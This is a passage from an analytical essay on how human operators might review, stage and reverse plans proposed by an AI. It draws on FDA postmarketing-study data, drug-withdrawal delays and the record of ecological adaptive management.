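A capable AI may eventually forecast better than the experts in these records, many of whom forecast poorly. If its plans failed at a tenth of the drug withdrawal rate, the chance of at least one failure in 50 plans would fall from 49% to about 7%. But if the operator then approved 500 plans because the AI worked so quickly, the chance would return to 49%. An operator who cares about total harm has to consider the number of plans as well as the quality of each.

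Some AI plans would also go through existing human reviews. A company whose AI designs a medicine still has to run trials and apply to the FDA, and a dam planned by an AI still needs a permit. The operator's approval adds to the protection these reviews give, but it matters more for plans that no regulator examines, such as changes to a company's software.

None of these differences has been quantified, so nobody can adjust the 1.4% to get a figure for AI. The kinds of mistake probably carry over better than the rates do. An operator reading a list of effects has the same difficulty noticing what is missing as a student given a shortened fault tree, whether a person or an AI wrote the list.

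### Trying a plan on a small scale

Mistakes in drug review are tolerable partly because approval isn't the last safeguard. A small group of volunteers takes a new drug before it goes on sale, doctors can report bad reactions afterwards, and a regulator can restrict it or take it off the market. A reviewer can miss a fair amount without disaster if these safeguards work.

Suppose an AI proposes a change to a bank's software that will make 1 customer in 1,000 lose money. If the bank applies it to a million customers at once, about 1,000 people are harmed, whereas a trial on 10,000 customers would harm about 10. But the trial helps the remaining 990,000 only if somebody notices the losses. If each affected customer had a 10% chance of reporting the loss, which is higher than the estimated reporting rate for bad drug reactions, there would be a 37% chance that the bank would receive no reports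 and go ahead.

Approval can be provisional too. After an accelerated approval, the FDA requires a further trial to confirm that the drug helps patients. Of 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval, 33 had gained regular approval by the time of the study, 11 had been withdrawn, and 8 still had provisional approval. Only 2 withdrawals were for safety, so most of the 11 presumably had another cause, such as a trial that failed to confirm the benefit. A provisional approval can evidently be reversed, though these drugs were also approved on weaker evidence than most.

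A drug's approval gets harder to reverse once people depend on the drug. The World's *New study finds after drug approvals are fast tracked* (2017) quotes Robert Califf, a former head of FDA, on a drug whose maker hasn't finished the required trial. He asked whether a patient who thought the drug was working would want it withdrawn "just because the company hadn't gotten a study done". An AI's plan could become hard to reverse in a similar way. A company that has run its warehouses on an AI's schedule for two years may have sold the trucks it would need to return to the old one.

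### Required studies that finish late

The FDA often approves a drug while important questions are still open and requires the company to study them afterward. This protects patients only if the company does the studies. Of the 110 new drugs and biologics the FDA approved from 2009 through 2012, 97 came with at least one required study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

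In its report for fiscal 2024, FDA counted 1,636 required studies still open, of which 489 (30%) were behind their original schedule. Studies in children had the highest share behind schedule, at 41%. About 25% of the studies of serious safety risks were behind, so the overall figure somewhat overstates delays in safety monitoring.

But a study can be "on schedule" before it has produced any results. The previous year's edition of FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* explains that a study that has not enrolled any patients counts as on schedule until its planned start date passes. More than half of the 1,147 studies on schedule in 2024 had not begun.

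It is more informative to follow the studies required in a single year. FDA required 316 in fiscal 2018. By September 2024, at least six years later, this is where they stood:

| Status | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA had accepted the final report | 112 | 35% |
| FDA had the report but had not yet accepted it | 19 | 6% |
| Behind schedule | 75 | 24% |
| FDA had released the company from the study | 64 | 20% |
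| On schedule but unfinished or not begun | 46 | 15% |

FDA says most of the requirements from the earlier years have been fulfilled, but its example is the 35% for 2018, which is the largest group but not a majority. FDA grants a release when a study is no longer feasible or useful, or when the drug has left the market, so a release isn't necessarily a failure. Still, only about two in five of these studies had produced a final report.

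Critics and FDA have argued about such figures before. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*, describes a *New England Journal of Medicine* paper which found that, after five or six years, companies had completed 54% of post-approval studies and had not started 20%. FDA officials replied that 88% of required studies were on schedule. They also objected that the critics had mixed required studies with voluntary ones and had counted as "not started" some studies that companies had begun and later ended. Those objections are fair, but the 54% and 88% figures are compatible, because a study can be on schedule for years before it is finished. The critics also knew of no case in which FDA had fined a company for missing a deadline, though it had been able to since 2007.

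Europe's record was worse than that of the United States in one comparison. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* checked the studies that regulators had required for certain cancer drugs, after a median of about seven years. Half of the European approvals still had unfinished obligations, all of them late. In the United States, companies had met all their obligations for 13 of 17 approvals, 5 of them on time.

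Some studies also can't show whether a drug caused the effects they recorded. South Korea requires companies to observe patients after a drug goes on sale. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* looked at 24 such studies, none of which had a comparison group. In one, of a drug for digestive disease, 12% of patients had a suspected reaction that wasn't on the label, though none of these reactions was serious. Without similar patients who weren't taking the drug, nobody could tell how many of the reactions it had caused.

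### How long withdrawal takes

Regulators can take years to act on a reported harm. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviews worldwide records of drugs that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Faster reports did not lead to faster withdrawal. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

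Some of that delay was reasonable. A first report usually describes one patient, whose illness may have had another cause, and a regulator who withdrew every drug after one report would leave few on sale. The researchers also studied only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so they left out reports that never led to a withdrawal.

The failure to investigate is harder to excuse. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) cites a study of 63 suspected reactions that doctors had described in five medical journals in 1997. Researchers never investigated 52 of them further, and controlled data supported the suspicion in only three cases. In the paper's own sample of drugs with reported deaths, 47% of those launched after 1950 stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death. At least 16 drugs remained available in some countries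 after other countries had withdrawn them.

An operator could often act much faster, because software engineers can restore an earlier version of a program in minutes, without the agreement of doctors or foreign governments. But an AI's plan can also cause harm in minutes, so the important comparison is between how fast the operator can respond and how fast the harm spreads.

### Adaptive management

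Conservationists who practise adaptive management also rely on correcting a project after approval. Morrison-Saunders and Arts (2024), in *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles*, say that this takes systematic monitoring rather than haphazard learning from mistakes. They also tell monitoring teams to look beyond the project site, because a project's effects extend beyond it.

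Published examples of adaptive management are much harder to find than recommendations of it. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found 1,336 articles on the subject, but only 61 were presented as accounts of adaptive management in practice. Those covered 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. The true number of projects is probably higher, since managers may well adjust their projects without writing papers about it. But if they don't publish what they measured, nobody else can tell whether the adjustments worked.

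Money is one obstacle. *Challenges during the execution, results, and monitoring phases of ecological restoration*, a national survey, found that 43 of 75 projects planned their monitoring in advance, but only 20 of those set aside funds for it. Another obstacle is that people don't decide beforehand what would count as failure. *Integrated Ecosystem Assessments* cites a review of salmon habitat restoration in which more than two-thirds of projects reported success but fewer than half had clear criteria for it.

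Ecological effects can also be slow to appear. *Grasping at water*, a review of freshwater conservation, notes that effects on long-lived fish may take decades to show, and that funding for monitoring after a project remains rare.

When people keep monitoring a project, they can find and correct effects that nobody predicted. *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance* (Morrison-Saunders, 1996) examined six projects in Western Australia and found that managers had responded to many impacts whether or not the assessment had mentioned them. At a mine in the Brazilian Amazon, staff rescue animals before clearing the forest and release them elsewhere. *Biodiversity Monitoring in Impact Assessment Follow-up* reports that people had moved into the areas around the release points, which exposed the animals to hunters, so the program changed the locations. Counting rescued animals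 would not have revealed this problem, because the animals were fine when staff released them.

Monitoring should be cheaper for many AI plans. Recording every transaction in a database costs much less than sending biologists into a forest, and an AI could read the records as they arrive. But the records cover only what somebody chose to record. An AI that changes a hospital's appointment system might log every booking but nothing about patients who gave up trying to book.

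### Which AI plans an operator could stage and reverse

These later safeguards would work much better for some plans than for others. The examples below are hypothetical, except for the wells and the insect.

| Plan | Would a small trial reveal the harm? | Could someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change how a shop's website calculates delivery charges | Probably, within days | Mostly, by restoring the old code and paying refunds |
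| Reorganize a company's database | Often, if the AI works on a copy first | Yes with a backup, though later entries may be lost |
| Send a city's drivers along a new route | Not if the harm is congestion | Yes, within hours |
| Drill wells across a rural district | Not for years, unless someone tests the water | The wells can be closed, but the cancers remain |
| Release an insect to control a weed | Perhaps not until it has spread | Probably not |
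| Publish instructions for making a dangerous chemical | No, because the first reader can copy them | No |

The new route shows that a successful trial can mislead. If the AI sends 1% of drivers down a quiet street, they get home sooner, but if it sends everyone, the street is blocked. The thistle weevil's effect on native plants also depended on the size of its population, which took decades to build up. A longer trial might have revealed the damage, but by then it would have been impossible to recall the insects.

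The operator can sometimes make a plan easier to reverse before approving it. An AI that wants to delete old files can first move them to an archive for a year. One that wants to switch a factory to a new supplier can keep the old contract running until the first deliveries arrive. These precautions cost money, but they protect against effects nobody listed as well as listed ones, provided the harm appears before the archive or the contract expires.

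If a plan can be tried in stages, the operator can decide in advance what to measure, how long to wait and what result would stop the next stage. It also helps to name someone with the authority to stop the plan and no stake in its success. Otherwise the people running the plan may explain away a bad result, as Merck did with the heart attacks, or extend the trial because too many customers already like the new system.

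A plan like the last one in the table can't be tested in stages. Nobody can publish dangerous instructions to only 1% of the world, and a rule that stops the next stage is useless if the first stage does all the damage. The operator has to catch the problem beforehand. A year of review and a panel of outside specialists would be excessive for a change in delivery charges, but they would be a modest burden here. If the operator refuses the plan, the only loss is whatever good it would have done.
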